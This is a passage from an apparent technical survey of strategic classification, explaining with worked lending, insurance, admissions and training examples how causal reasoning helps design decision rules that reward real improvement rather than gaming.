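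Even with these complications, the loss in true score is limited if people never spend more on a change than acceptance is worth to them, which Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest any reasonable model should ensure. Under the quadratic cost, somebody who spends at most B can lose at most √(2B·w*ᵀC⁻¹w*) of the true score, whatever the rule is and however badly they misread it. For the athletes, this is √50, or about 7.1 units of endurance, so only those who start between 60 and 67.1 could become unqualified.

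## Telling features that cause the label from features that only predict it

The formulas for a response all use w*, the effect of each feature on the true score. A designer who estimates w* by regression can get it wrong, because regression finds the weights that best predict the true score in past cases. Those weights are fine for predicting the outcomes of people who haven't responded to a classifier, but they can be too large, too small or of the wrong sign as estimates of what happens when somebody changes a feature. More data of the same kind won't correct these errors.

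### How an accurate predictor comes to reward a harmful change

Reverse causation is one reason a feature can predict a label without causing it. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. Either would produce the correlation the company sees, but only in the first case would applicants who contribute more to pass the screen become more skilled.

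A feature can predict the label without affecting it if the two share a cause. In a lending example from Góis and colleagues, income might affect whether somebody repays, while education predicts repayment only because socioeconomic status influences both. In a car insurance example from Shavit and colleagues, parents who worry about their children tend to drive minivans and to drive defensively, but a customer who buys a minivan to get a lower premium drives no more carefully than before.

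If a feature predicts the label only because the label causes it or a third factor causes both, raising the feature doesn't change the label, so raising it is gaming. Gaming lowers the true label only if it diverts effort from something useful, as when memorizing answers for a coding test takes time away from practice.

An omitted cause can do harm more directly when a feature affects the true score but, in past cases, was also correlated with another cause that the designer didn't measure. The feature's regression weight then combines both effects. If they have opposite signs and the hidden cause's effect is stronger, the weight has the wrong sign.

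Take the lender who counts credit accounts. Let x be a borrower's number of accounts, h the borrower's financial resources, which the lender can't see, and y the true score, expected repayment. (The letter h no longer stands for the classifier, which is f from here on.) All three are measured from their averages, and

y = 2h − x,  x = h + u,

where u is independent of h, Var(h) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25. One more account strains the budget and lowers y by one. But people with more resources hold more accounts, so in the lender's records accounts and repayment rise together. Substituting for x gives y = h − u. The covariance of x and y is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the variance of x is 1.25, and regression gives x a weight of 0.75/1.25 = +0.6.

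The same number comes from adding the two effects. In past cases, one extra account went along with 0.8 extra units of resources on average, since Cov(h, x)/Var(x) = 1/1.25. Each unit of resources adds 2 to the label and each account directly subtracts 1, so the regression weight is −1 + 2·0.8 = 0.6. If the lender could measure h and include it, regression would return the correct effects, 2 for resources and −1 for accounts.

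Higher accuracy does not prevent this problem. The correlation between x and y is 0.6, the same as the weight, and if Var(u) falls to 0.01, both rise to about 0.98. The feature then predicts repayment almost perfectly, but one more account still lowers repayment by one.

If the lender publishes the score 0.6x and each borrower maximizes the score minus ½a², where a is the change in x, everybody opens 0.6 more accounts. The lender's score rises by 0.36 and expected repayment falls by 0.6. Refitting the regression on the new data doesn't reveal the mistake, because everybody has moved by the same amount. The slope is still 0.6, and only the intercept changes, from 0 to −0.96. To the lender it would look as if all borrowers had become worse risks for some outside reason, while those with more accounts were still better risks than the rest. If only a random half of the borrowers respond, the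 refitted slope falls only to about 0.49.

### The improvement that a classifier induces

The quantity the lender needs is what Miller and colleagues call the improvement incentivized by a classifier. They define it with a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable, computing it from its causes and a noise term. The noise terms stand for everything else about a person. To represent someone changing a feature, one replaces that feature's equation with the new value and leaves her noise terms alone. If x' is the response to f of a person with features x, then

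I(f) = E[Y_{X:=x'}({X = x})] − E[Y].

The term Y_{X:=x'}({X = x}) is the true label that a person whose features were x would have if she changed them to x'. I(f) is the average of this term over everybody, minus the average label when nobody responds.

The lending example shows how this term differs from an ordinary prediction. A borrower with x = 1 has expected resources of 0.8 and an expected y of 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. If she moves to x' = 1.6, her resources are still 0.8, so her expected y falls to 1.6 − 1.6 = 0. Borrowers who had x = 1.6 all along have expected resources of 1.28 and an expected y of 0.96. At x = 1.6, the lender's records contain only these borrowers. Over the whole population, I(f) is −0.6, whereas predicting the change from the observed relation between x and y gives +0.36.

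Miller and colleagues point out that I(f) is a treatment effect, with exposure to the classifier as the treatment. A designer can therefore measure it if there is a trial.

### Why a reliable method must contain causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues also prove by reduction that designing classifiers with I(f) > 0 is at least as hard as working out what causes what, in the sense that any method for the design problem could be used to solve the causal one.

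The causal problem is to find which way the arrows point in a graph where each arrow runs from a cause to one of its direct effects. Without arrowheads, the graph is called the skeleton and shows only which variables are directly linked. Past data alone generally can't determine the directions. Suppose X and Y are yes-or-no variables, each equal to 1 for half the population, and they agree in 80% of people. These data fit both X causing Y and Y causing X. Setting X to 1 for everyone would raise the average of Y from 0.5 to 0.8 if X causes Y, but wouldn't change Y if Y causes X.

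The design problem takes two inputs, the joint distribution of the features and the label, and a cost function for changing features. The output must be a classifier with I(f) > 0, or a report of failure if none exists. Now suppose somebody has a procedure that always solves it. To orient the link between two variables A and B:

1. Treat B as the label and all the other variables as features.
2. Choose a cost function under which changing A is free and changing anything else costs more than any classifier's decision could be worth. People will then change only A.
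3. Run the procedure.
4. If B causes A, then A can't also influence B, because the graph has no cycles. No change in A can raise B, so the procedure must report failure.
5. If A causes B, some change in A raises the average of B. A classifier that rewards exactly that change will bring it about, so the procedure must return a classifier.

Running the procedure once for each link orients the whole graph. In step 5, the best new value of A may depend on a person's starting value, but the classifier receives A only after the change. Miller and colleagues therefore add a copy of A to the features to preserve the starting value.

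In the example where X and Y agree in 80% of people, the procedure would get the same inputs in both worlds but have to give different answers. So no procedure that uses only the distribution and the costs can always be right. Any procedure that always succeeds must also use causal information, even if its inventor never mentions causes.

Miller and colleagues write that their results are "not hardness results per se", and that the only obstacles are the usual ones in causal inference. A designer who already knows the causal graph, or can run experiments, may find the problem easy. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for any label and any costs, and a designer with one label doesn't need a procedure that general. If a single classifier raises the average label, that shows only that something people changed is a cause of the label. The classifier's own features may still not be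 causal. For example, a classifier that uses a test mark can raise the average label because people practise more to get a higher mark.

The proof assumes in step 5 that whenever A causes B, some change in A raises B on average. Miller and colleagues prove this for a large class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails in their example Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and averages zero, because X affects Y but no value of X raises the average of Y. Their models also exclude hidden common causes, so a lender who can't see borrowers' resources is worse off than the designer in the theorem.

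The theorem also doesn't make it hard to avoid harm. A classifier that ignores everything people can change induces no response, so I(f) = 0, and building one requires no causal knowledge. However, it loses whatever accuracy those features would have added.

Some earlier work seemed to avoid causal questions by assuming a cost function under which changes that raise the label more always cost more and changes that don't raise it are free. Miller and colleagues show that writing down such a function requires already knowing the answers to those questions. When the label is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, a feature that costs something to raise by one unit is a cause with a positive effect. If lowering it costs something, the effect is negative, and if both are free, the feature isn't a cause.

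### Publishing different rules to different people

Shavit and colleagues answer that a designer isn't confined to past data. Publishing a rule changes what people do, so each new rule is an experiment on the causes of the outcome. Their procedure for finding the rule that most improves outcomes has one round without incentives and one round for each visible feature:

1. Give a group of people a rule with all weights zero, and record their average outcome.
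2. For each visible feature in turn, give a new group a rule that rewards only that feature, and record how far their average outcome differs from that of the unrewarded group.
3. Put these differences in a list, ν, and scale it to length 1. The result is the estimated best rule among those of length 1.

With d visible features this takes d + 1 rounds. The rounds don't depend on each other's results, so a designer can run them all at once on separate groups. The number of people needed in each round is proportional to d and inversely proportional to the shortfall from the best achievable outcome that the designer will accept. The designer doesn't need to know which actions people can take, or how many hidden features there are.

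Besides helping to find the best rule, the list ν can be used to check any proposed rule for deterioration. In this model, a rule with weights w changes the average true score by νᵀw, so a designer who has estimated ν only needs to compute this product and see whether it is negative.

For the car insurer, the changes worked out earlier were +2 for rewarding car ownership, 0 for minivans and −1 for motorcycle licences, so ν = (2, 0, −1). Scaled to length 1, the rule gives car ownership a weight of 0.89 and the licence −0.45, and the model predicts a rise of about 2.24. That prediction assumes that penalizing licences makes people unlearn riding and lose the recklessness that came with it. If they can't, the rise is only about 1.79, less than the 2 the insurer would get by putting all the weight on car ownership. The procedure tests only rewards, so a designer should be wary when the resulting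 rule includes a penalty.

In the lending example, the lender could offer no reward to 100 borrowers and a reward of 1 per account to another 100. Expected repayment would be one unit lower in the rewarded group. The standard error of the difference is √(2·1.25/100), or about 0.16, so the harm would be easy to detect. A reward of 0.1 would lower repayment by only 0.1 per person, but measuring that drop with the same relative precision takes 10,000 people per group, which raises the total loss from 100 units to 1,000. The smaller reward makes more sense if small losses do little damage and large ones push people into default.

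The procedure assumes that outcomes are a weighted sum of the features plus noise, that people best-respond with a squared effort cost, and that new people arrive in each round. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments make decisions less accurate while they last, and recommend the method where outcomes arrive quickly, as with short-term creditworthiness but not long-term professional success. A designer who runs the rounds in parallel has to keep people from acting on another group's rule. The designer also has to see everyone's outcome, which is easier for an insurer that sets premiums than for a bank, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

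Learning w* itself is harder. In Shavit and colleagues' method, the designer first withholds the rule to see how features vary on their own, then rewards each feature in turn to learn how people can change them. The designer uses that knowledge to choose the rule whose responses will be most informative, and runs an ordinary regression on the resulting data. The number of rounds again grows in proportion to d, but the method works only if the designer can see every feature that affects the outcome, and if features vary in every direction once people respond. The insurer, who can't see how defensively people drive, could learn that rewarding licences does harm without learning that a licence on its own does good.

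### Using the rule as an instrument

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) shows how to recover w* despite one kind of hidden cause. In its example, a university admits students on a rolling basis and predicts each applicant's college grades. Applicants' backgrounds affect their starting test scores and school grades, and how much they gain from studying. Background also affects their college grades in other ways. The university can't observe background, and applicants can't change it. Ordinary regression therefore confuses the effect of a test score with the effect of background.

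An instrumental variable is something that moves the features without being tangled up with the hidden cause. Harris and colleagues propose the rule itself. To serve as an instrument, it must influence the features, influence the outcome only through those features, and be independent of people's backgrounds. People's responses take care of the influence on the features. For independence, the university can vary the weights at random from one applicant to the next, around some reasonable rule. The estimate then takes three steps:

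1. Regress the features on the weights that each person faced. This gives Ω, a table of how far each feature moves when each weight rises by one.
2. Regress the outcomes on the same weights. This gives λ, a list of how far the outcome moves when each weight rises by one.
3. Solve Ωw* = λ for w*.

In the lending example, raising the weight on accounts by one makes borrowers open one more account and lowers repayment by one. Dividing the change in repayment by the change in accounts gives −1/1 = −1, which is the true effect, whereas ordinary regression gave +0.6. The lender doesn't need to see borrowers' resources because the weights are random, so borrowers who faced high weights had the same resources on average as those who faced low ones.

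Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on a dataset of 1,000 real students. They set the true effect of the SAT, an American university entrance test, to zero and that of high-school grades to 0.5. Disadvantaged applicants started with lower scores and lower expected college grades, and needed more effort to improve. Across 5,000 applicants, ordinary regression kept estimating that a 100-point rise in SAT score raised college grade average by about 0.05 points. The instrumental estimate converged on the true effects, and its error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of applicants. The simulated applicants followed the model exactly, so the experiment confirms the statistics but gives no evidence about real students. Harris and colleagues say that users would have to verify, in each setting, that people know the rule and respond rationally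 at a quadratic cost.

The random variation also gives applicants with identical files different scores, which Harris and colleagues acknowledge some may consider unfair. A university can reduce the variation, but according to their error bound, halving the variance of the weights means it needs four times as many applicants for the same guarantee. They also apply the method to historical records from a period in which the rule changed. This is easier, but risky if the institution changed its rule because the applicants were changing, since the weights would then not be independent of applicants' backgrounds.

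The method fails when people's responses change a hidden cause. Harris and colleagues note that this is why the rule is not a valid instrument in Shavit and colleagues' model. For the car insurer, the three steps would estimate the effect of a licence as −1 instead of +1, because they would include the effect of the added recklessness.

A designer who only wants to know whether a rule will lower the true score can avoid that error by stopping after step 2. The list λ from that step equals ν, the change in outcome per unit of reward. It is correct whether or not the response also changes hidden causes, because estimating it requires only the random variation in the rule. The effects w* are worth the extra assumption if people's options are likely to change, because w* will still apply after ν is out of date. Options could change, for example, if somebody starts selling a cheaper way to raise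 a feature.

### Recommending only the actions that raise the target

Causal knowledge can also inform the advice that rejected people receive, which researchers call recourse. A common form, the counterfactual explanation, gives the smallest change in features that would lead the classifier to accept the person. Another form, causal recourse, looks for the easiest action that leads to acceptance, allowing for the effects of features on one another, but neither form accounts for the true label.

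König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, recommend actions that improve a person's true label rather than only the classifier's decision. Their method picks the action that takes the least effort while giving the person at least a chosen probability γ of a favorable true label. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid. A classifier that uses symptoms might accept a visitor who takes cough drops, but the method would recommend vaccination because cough drops don't make anybody less infectious. The classifier can still use symptoms, so the designer doesn't have to give up a predictive feature.

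The most precise version requires the full structural causal model, with every equation. A less demanding version requires only the causal graph and no hidden common causes. It estimates an action's effect among people who have the same values for the features that the action doesn't affect. Under those conditions, the relation between features and label stays the same when people act on causes, so the classifier remains accurate and its predictions reflect the improvement. If the classifier accepts people above a predicted probability t, someone who follows the advice is accepted with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this minimum is 90%.

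König and colleagues compared the three kinds of advice in simulations where they knew the true causes. In the settings that allowed gaming, people who followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse almost never improved. In a simulated hiring problem, the advice from both methods was only to polish applicants' profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for instance by adding more commits (recorded changes). The advice from the improvement-focused method was to get a degree or gain experience. This took more effort, but other classifiers trained on the same data also nearly always accepted people who did it, whereas they were unlikely to accept people who followed the easier advice.

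Advice to change a feature that is only an effect of the label can also stop working once many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tools that generate GitHub commits automatically. If many rejected applicants use them, activity stops predicting skill, the next version of the classifier may give it no weight, and the applicants get rejected again after doing what they were told. People learn something from a master's degree, so a retrained classifier will probably keep giving it weight. In the paper's experiments, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often became invalid in this way, while improvement-focused advice remained valid across a wide range of simulated populations. The paper recommends advising people to act only on causes of the label.

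That restriction isn't enough by itself. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, had proposed a simpler method that looks for a point the classifier accepts while changing only causes of the label. They warned that with unobserved causes, the relation between features and label can shift even when people change true causes. In the lending example, the number of accounts affects repayment and the lender's score rises with it, so the simpler method would mistakenly recommend that rejected borrowers open more accounts. The 2022 method would reject that advice if the designer's causal graph included borrowers' resources, but would make the same mistake if the graph left them out.

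Advice also doesn't change the incentive. The hospital's classifier still accepts people who take cough drops, and anyone who knows that can choose this easier option. Recourse of this kind protects people who learn about the rule mainly from the advice.

### Assuming that the observed relation survives

Shrivastava and colleagues instead avoid the need for experiments by assuming that the relation between features and label in past data still holds after people respond, and that raising a feature never lowers the probability of a positive label. They write this probability, P(Y=1|X=x), as g(w*ᵀx), where g never decreases and no weight in w* is negative. A designer can fit this formula to past data and use it to predict the result of any response.

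They give several reasons for this assumption. Designers often don't know the field well enough to sort features into causes and non-causes, and labels after the response don't exist before deployment. The assumed form covers standard models such as logistic regression, and other work on improvement commonly assumes that the label rises with the relevant features. Given this form, a designer needs only an accurate estimate of w* from past data to predict labels at points that people will reach only after responding.

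The assumption is itself a strong causal claim, and those reasons for wanting it to be true, though good, aren't evidence for it. Miller and colleagues call a fixed function from features to true quality the strongest possible causal model, because it makes the features the complete cause of the label. Shrivastava and colleagues allow the label to be random, but still assume that changing the features changes its probability exactly as the past data suggest.

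They checked the assumption on four real datasets: two on income, one on law students passing the bar exam, and one on home-equity credit. They dropped non-numerical and binary features, reversed the sign of any feature associated with bad outcomes, and fitted a logistic regression. Every weight was positive. On the law data, the standardized weights were 0.62 for the law school admission test, 0.23 for undergraduate grades and 1.31 for a further grade average. The predicted probabilities were within 0.03 of the actual rates on average. The AUC, which is the chance that a random qualified person gets a higher prediction than a random unqualified one, ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. The fit was poorer for people over 60 or working more than 60 hours a week, for whom the model predicted high incomes too often.

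Positive weights are weak evidence here, because reversing the signs of unfavourable features makes positive weights likely. One of the three features in each income dataset is age, which nobody can raise through effort. Shrivastava and colleagues also verified that no qualified person lost their label in their simulation. But the program allows only unqualified people to change label, so deterioration could not have appeared with any data.

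The harmful feature in the lending example passes the checks that used past data. Suppose h and u follow bell curves, and a borrower is qualified if y is above zero. Then P(Y=1|X=x) is a smooth curve that rises with x, as the assumption requires, and the AUC is about 0.78, higher than in the home-equity data. If the lender then accepts anyone with x of at least 0, borrowers who move from x = −0.5 to 0 see their chance of being qualified fall from 37% to 19%, because they now have more accounts and the same resources. Under the assumption, it would have risen to 50%.

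Reverse causation, a common cause and an omitted cause would each break the assumption in the same way. The observed relation can rise smoothly in every feature, as assumed, but it stops holding once people respond to the classifier. With pure reverse causation or a pure common cause, the response is gaming and doesn't produce the promised improvement. With an omitted cause, the response can lower the true label, as it does for the lender. Data from before the response can't distinguish any of these cases from one in which the assumption holds. Shrivastava and colleagues concede that nobody can test the assumption on pre-deployment data and that the improvement rates in their experiments are not an independent test of it.

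So the designer has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the particular features. It is reasonable for coursework that teaches the relevant skill. It is doubtful for the outside estimate of credit risk that had the largest weight in the home-equity data, since that estimate records a person's creditworthiness but doesn't cause it. A designer who can't tell whether the assumption holds can run a small trial. In the lender's case, the assumption implies that a reward of 1 per account will raise average y by 0.6, but comparing the two groups of 100 borrowers would show it falling by about 1.

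## Choosing the features, weights and cut-off

A designer who knows the causal effects still has to decide what the rule should achieve. Shavit and colleagues separate three aims that can call for different rules: predicting outcomes accurately after people respond, making those outcomes as good as possible, and giving each feature a weight equal to its true effect.

### Accuracy, better outcomes and true weights

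In Shavit and colleagues' car insurance example, the insurer would need to reward a different feature for each aim. Rewarding car ownership gives the best outcomes, rewarding minivans improves accuracy, and a rule with the true weights would reward only the motorcycle licence.

The example of the lender who counts credit accounts shows how large the conflict can be, because borrowers with more accounts repay better even though each extra account lowers repayment. The table compares three weights on accounts, assuming that everybody responds, that closing an account is as easy as opening one, and that the lender refits the score's constant term to the new data.

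| Weight on accounts | Mean squared error | Change in average repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| −1 (the true effect) | 4.00 | +1 |

The most accurate of these rules is the only one that does harm. The rule that uses the true weight gives the best outcomes, but its error is five times as large because it rates well-off borrowers with many accounts as the worst risks.

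Shavit and colleagues split the squared error after people respond into two parts: the rule's error on people as they were, and its error in predicting how the response changes their outcomes. Under the lender's rule, the second error is the same for everyone, so lowering the constant removes it, and it doesn't count against the rule as it should.

A designer who cares about both accuracy and outcomes can optimise a weighted combination of the two. The search is usually hard because the error can have several local minima. Shavit and colleagues give a workable procedure for cases where the rule fitted to past data overestimates the effect of responses on outcomes. In their model, a response always raises the score, so any fitted rule that worsens outcomes meets this condition. However, the procedure tests many rules and needs a new group of people for each.

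Shavit and colleagues state that the true weights w* satisfy all three aims if the designer can see every feature that matters. This is true for accuracy, but not always for outcomes. Suppose the athlete's selectors measure both endurance and sprint power but care only about endurance. Under the earlier cost matrix, the true weights (1, 0) raise her endurance by 1.25. Weights of (0.93, −0.37), which have the same length, raise it by 1.35, because the penalty on sprint power discourages sprint training. The true weights are still the better choice, since she could avoid the penalty by running slowly at the trial.

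Accept-or-reject decisions have the same conflict. Horowitz and Rosenfeld describe a population in which half of the unqualified people could become qualified by responding and the other half never could. Suppose there are 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people. If a rule leads all the unqualified people to respond, 50 become qualified, but the rule wrongly accepts the other 50. A rule that none of them can meet makes no errors, but none of them become qualified.

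### Using only causal features

Rewarding a feature that doesn't affect the label encourages people to game the classifier, so an obvious remedy is to drop such features. Góis and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a classifier built only on causal features makes no errors after people respond. In their model, the label depends on causal features and a hidden state, and other features predict the label only because they are linked to the hidden state. Some values of the causal features are ambiguous, in that whether people with those values are qualified depends on the hidden state.

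Their Theorem 4.6 requires the following:

- The causal features and the hidden state fully determine the label, through a true score that changes continuously with the causal features.
- Each causal feature has a favourable direction, the same for every hidden state, and moving in that direction never lowers the true score.
- From any ambiguous point, a move of limited size reaches a point where people are qualified whatever their hidden state.
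- The cost of a move is its length, and acceptance is worth enough to pay for the longest move that anyone in the ambiguous region needs to make.

The classifier accepts only people at or beyond the upper edge of the ambiguous region, so everyone it accepts is qualified. For everyone inside the region, acceptance is worth the effort of reaching the edge, so they all move there and end up qualified and accepted. People below the region either don't find the move worth the effort and remain unqualified, or make it and become qualified. The classifier still makes no errors if acceptance later becomes more valuable, which matters because designers rarely know how much effort people will make to be accepted.

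In a worked example, the causal feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and half the population has a favourable hidden state. People with that state are qualified from −0.5 upwards, and everyone else is qualified from 0 upwards. Under the theorem, the cut-off is 0. If acceptance is worth 0.5, everyone between −0.5 and 0 moves up to 0, and the classifier accepts 75% of the population, all of them qualified. The linear classifier that was most accurate before anyone responded also uses the non-causal feature. After people respond, it accepts about 87% of the population, including unqualified people who make up 16% of the population.

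If acceptance is worth only 0.4, the causal cut-off leaves 2.5% of the population qualified but rejected, because reaching it would take more effort than acceptance is worth to them. Góis and colleagues find that this cut-off is still the best linear rule until the value of acceptance drops to one third. Just below one third, a rule that also uses the non-causal feature makes fewer errors.

The stricter rule accepts fewer people and makes those who respond spend slightly more on average. But wrongful acceptance can hurt the person accepted, as when a borrower defaults and loses a home. In the example, people are better off on average under the causal rule if the later harm to a wrongly accepted person is about 0.43 or more, which is less than the 0.5 that acceptance is worth.

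If labels are partly random, the hidden state can matter everywhere and the theorem no longer applies. For this case, Góis and colleagues use cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, and split the loss after the response into three parts:

- **Incomplete information:** the loss from not seeing the hidden state.
- **Transfer error:** the loss from relying on a relation in past data that responses have since changed.
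- **Entropy:** the randomness that would remain even if the designer could see everything.

The causal classifier that performs best on past data has no transfer error, and its loss from incomplete information is bounded. A classifier that uses every feature has more information about the hidden state, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

Their simulations fit this account. As people became willing to put in more effort, the best linear rule put less weight on the non-causal feature and eventually ignored it. When the non-causal feature was much easier to change than the causal one, the causal classifier did far better than one using both. When the causal feature was much easier to change, it did only slightly worse. Góis and colleagues repeated the tests with the incomes and ages of real loan applicants, but they had to simulate the hidden state and repayment. They used age as the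 non-causal feature and let the simulated applicants change it, so these tests are weak evidence of how real applicants behave.

The theorem's conditions also rule out every kind of deterioration in the earlier examples. Because cost is just the length of the move, the athlete has no reason to let her endurance fall while she trains for power. Responses can't change the hidden state, so learning to ride a motorcycle couldn't make anyone reckless. The model also has causal features that are independent of the hidden state, whereas the lender's accounts depend on borrowers' resources. The licence and the number of accounts are both causal features, so a rule that uses only causal features and is fitted to past data could still reward them and do harm.

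### What dropping predictive features costs

Horowitz and Rosenfeld explain how the choice of features affects the data a designer sees after deployment. If the rule uses only non-causal features, responses don't change anyone's label, but they change who has which feature values. For example, people who move up to just reach the cut-off keep the labels they had at their lower scores. A designer who knows how people respond can work out the new mix of people at each feature value from past data.

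If the rule uses only causal features, and these are independent of the hidden causes, the chance of a positive label at each feature value stays the same when people respond. Only the number of people at each value changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. But people may move to values that were rare in the past data, where the designer's estimates are poor.

To get the benefit of both kinds of feature, Horowitz and Rosenfeld propose an algorithm that works in rounds:

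1. Fit a model that predicts the label from all the features, using people who have not yet responded to a classifier.
2. Choose a classifier by simulating each person's response and predicting the label that would follow. The prediction uses the new values of the causal features and the old values of the others, because the old values still carry information about the hidden causes.
3. Deploy the classifier and record people's features and labels after they respond.
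4. Estimate what their non-causal features were beforehand, add the new data, refit the model and repeat.

An optional exploration term favours classifiers that lead people to feature values with little data. This helps the model learn, but the designer knows least about the consequences of those values, so the term is hard to justify when deterioration would do serious damage.

The researchers tested the algorithm on two public datasets, one on card fraud and one on spammers in a social network. Nobody knows how these people's labels would have changed, so the tests used simulated responses and labels from a fitted model. In the spam data, they altered one causal feature so that increasing it helped up to a point and then did harm. The table shows accuracy after the response and, in the last two columns, the share of people who lost a positive label.

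| Method | Accuracy, fraud | Accuracy, spam | Lost label, fraud | Lost label, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Anticipates responses but assumes fixed labels | 78.4% | 84.0% | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrains on all data so far, all features | 71.6% | 78.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Retrains on all data so far, causal features only | 63.6% | 79.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
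| Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm, with exploration | 87.8% | 92.7% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The method that assumed fixed labels did the most harm because it pushed people past the point where the altered spam feature stopped helping. It was 91.2% accurate on the spam data when judged by people's old labels. That differs from its actual accuracy by 7.2 points, which matches the share of people who lost a positive label, as expected when almost nobody gains one.

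Retraining without the non-causal features, rather than with them, lowered accuracy by eight points on the fraud data and made almost no difference on the spam data. In the spam data, it also raised the share of people who lost a positive label from 0.1% to 1.1%, probably because the classifier relied more on the altered feature.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm was the most accurate on both datasets, but on the fraud data 1.7% of people lost a positive label while 13.8% gained one. Maximising accuracy permits such losses if they bring enough correct decisions elsewhere. When responding to the spam classifier cost twice as much, 1.9% of people lost a positive label even under a version of the algorithm that was given the true labelling rule.

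The designer must also sort the features into causal and non-causal ones for the algorithm. Mistakes in this sorting lowered the algorithm's accuracy only gradually, whereas discarding the same features lowered it quickly. A designer who is unsure about a feature may therefore get better accuracy by keeping it than by dropping it.

### Setting weights by the effort they induce

A designer can ask which actions each set of weights makes worthwhile, instead of sorting features. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, represent the problem as an effort graph with actions on one side and features on the other. Each link shows how much a unit of effort on an action contributes to a feature. People divide a fixed amount of effort among the actions, with constant or diminishing returns, and the designer sees only the features.

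In their example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Students can cheat on the test, copy their homework answers or study, which helps with both. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. The teacher can still get students to study by choosing how much each mark counts. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying stays the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points, so students cheat.

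If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark, a student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes to spare. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks can then make studying worthwhile. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition for this example, the teacher can induce pure studying exactly when two ratios add up to at least 1. The first is the test points from an hour of studying divided by those from an hour of cheating, and the second is the homework points from an hour of studying divided by those from an hour of copying. The sum is 4/3 in the earlier case and 2/3 in this one.

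They also prove that if any monotone rule can induce a given division of effort, a linear one can. Under a monotone rule, higher features never lead to a worse result, and there is always some feature worth raising. The argument has two cases:

- Suppose some mix of other actions produces features at least as high for less effort. People can then switch to that mix and use the effort they save to raise their result further. This works against every monotone rule, so none can induce the action the designer wants.
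- Suppose no such mix exists. A duality theorem from linear programming then guarantees a set of non-negative weights under which no other action earns more per unit of effort. Because returns never increase, someone who can't gain from a small shift of effort can't gain from a large one either.

A linear rule works whenever some monotone rule does. This also holds for combinations of actions, and an efficient algorithm finds suitable weights when they exist. Finding the best combination a designer can induce is computationally hard in general, but manageable when only a few actions are acceptable.

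In this model, no action lowers a feature, and the designer decides beforehand which actions are good. The athlete's sprint training breaks the first assumption because it lowers her endurance, but the same reasoning about effort applies. Suppose she has a fixed number of training hours and is scored on t·endurance + sprint power. An hour of running adds t to her score and an hour of sprint training adds 1 − 0.5t, so she runs only if t exceeds 2/3. At lower weights, she spends every hour on sprints and loses endurance. The break-even weight was 0.4 in the earlier example, where each extra hour of one kind of training was harder than the last. At t = 0.5, she would therefore gain endurance in the earlier example but lose it with fixed hours, so the selectors need to know whether athletes spread their effort or put it all into one kind of training.

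*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) allows features to affect one another. In its medical example, diet affects cholesterol and both affect the risk of heart disease, but a doctor may prefer that patients change their diet rather than take drugs. To predict what patients will do, the designer adds up the effects of changing a feature on the score, both directly and through other features, and compares the total with the effort the change takes.

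Suppose a score gives one point for each unit of reduction in cholesterol. A unit of drugs reduces cholesterol by one unit, a unit of change in diet reduces it by half a unit, and both take the same effort. If total effort is proportional to the sum of the two changes, patients change only the feature that earns the most points per unit of effort, so they all take drugs unless the score also gives diet its own weight above 0.5. If effort is instead the Euclidean length of the combined change, patients divide their effort in proportion to the points each feature earns per unit. For diet to make up at least 80% of that length, the designer has to give it a weight of about 0.83.

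With more than one desirable feature, mixing two rules that meet the designer's standard can produce one that doesn't, so the best rule is hard to find. This is partly because Efthymiou and colleagues measure effort by its Euclidean length. One unit of effort on diet has length 1, but the same unit split equally between diet and exercise has length 0.71. For a range of cost functions, the search becomes manageable if the designer concentrates on one desirable feature.

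People who are unsure about the rule, or about how features affect one another, put more effort into features whose payoff is high on average and fairly certain. If patients know exactly how drugs affect their score but have only a rough idea of how diet does, they will favour drugs even when the expected payoffs are equal. A designer who wants people to change their diet should therefore explain that part of the score clearly. Effort on the features the designer wants people to change can still fail to raise the true label, so the designer has to establish that effect separately.

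Haghtalab and colleagues (2020) maximise the true outcome itself. Shavit and colleagues describe this model as one where people have hidden features but no incentive to change them, and the effort of changing features equals the distance moved. The best score then weights each visible feature by its true effect. Finding the best classifier is harder, and Haghtalab and colleagues mainly develop approximation algorithms for it.

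The difficulty arises partly because a small increase in the cut-off can sharply reduce total improvement. In one example, four people have true scores of 40, 48, 50 and 55, and each can raise theirs by up to 10. With a cut-off of 58, three of them improve, by 21 points in total. At 59, the person who started at 48 gives up and the total falls to 13.

### Moving the cut-off

The simplest adjustment is to leave the features and weights alone and raise the cut-off. Shrivastava and colleagues work out by how much. In their model, acceptance is worth β, and raising feature j by one unit costs αⱼ. One unit of spending on that feature therefore raises the score by wⱼ/αⱼ. People choose the feature with the highest ratio and spend at most β, so the most they can gain is

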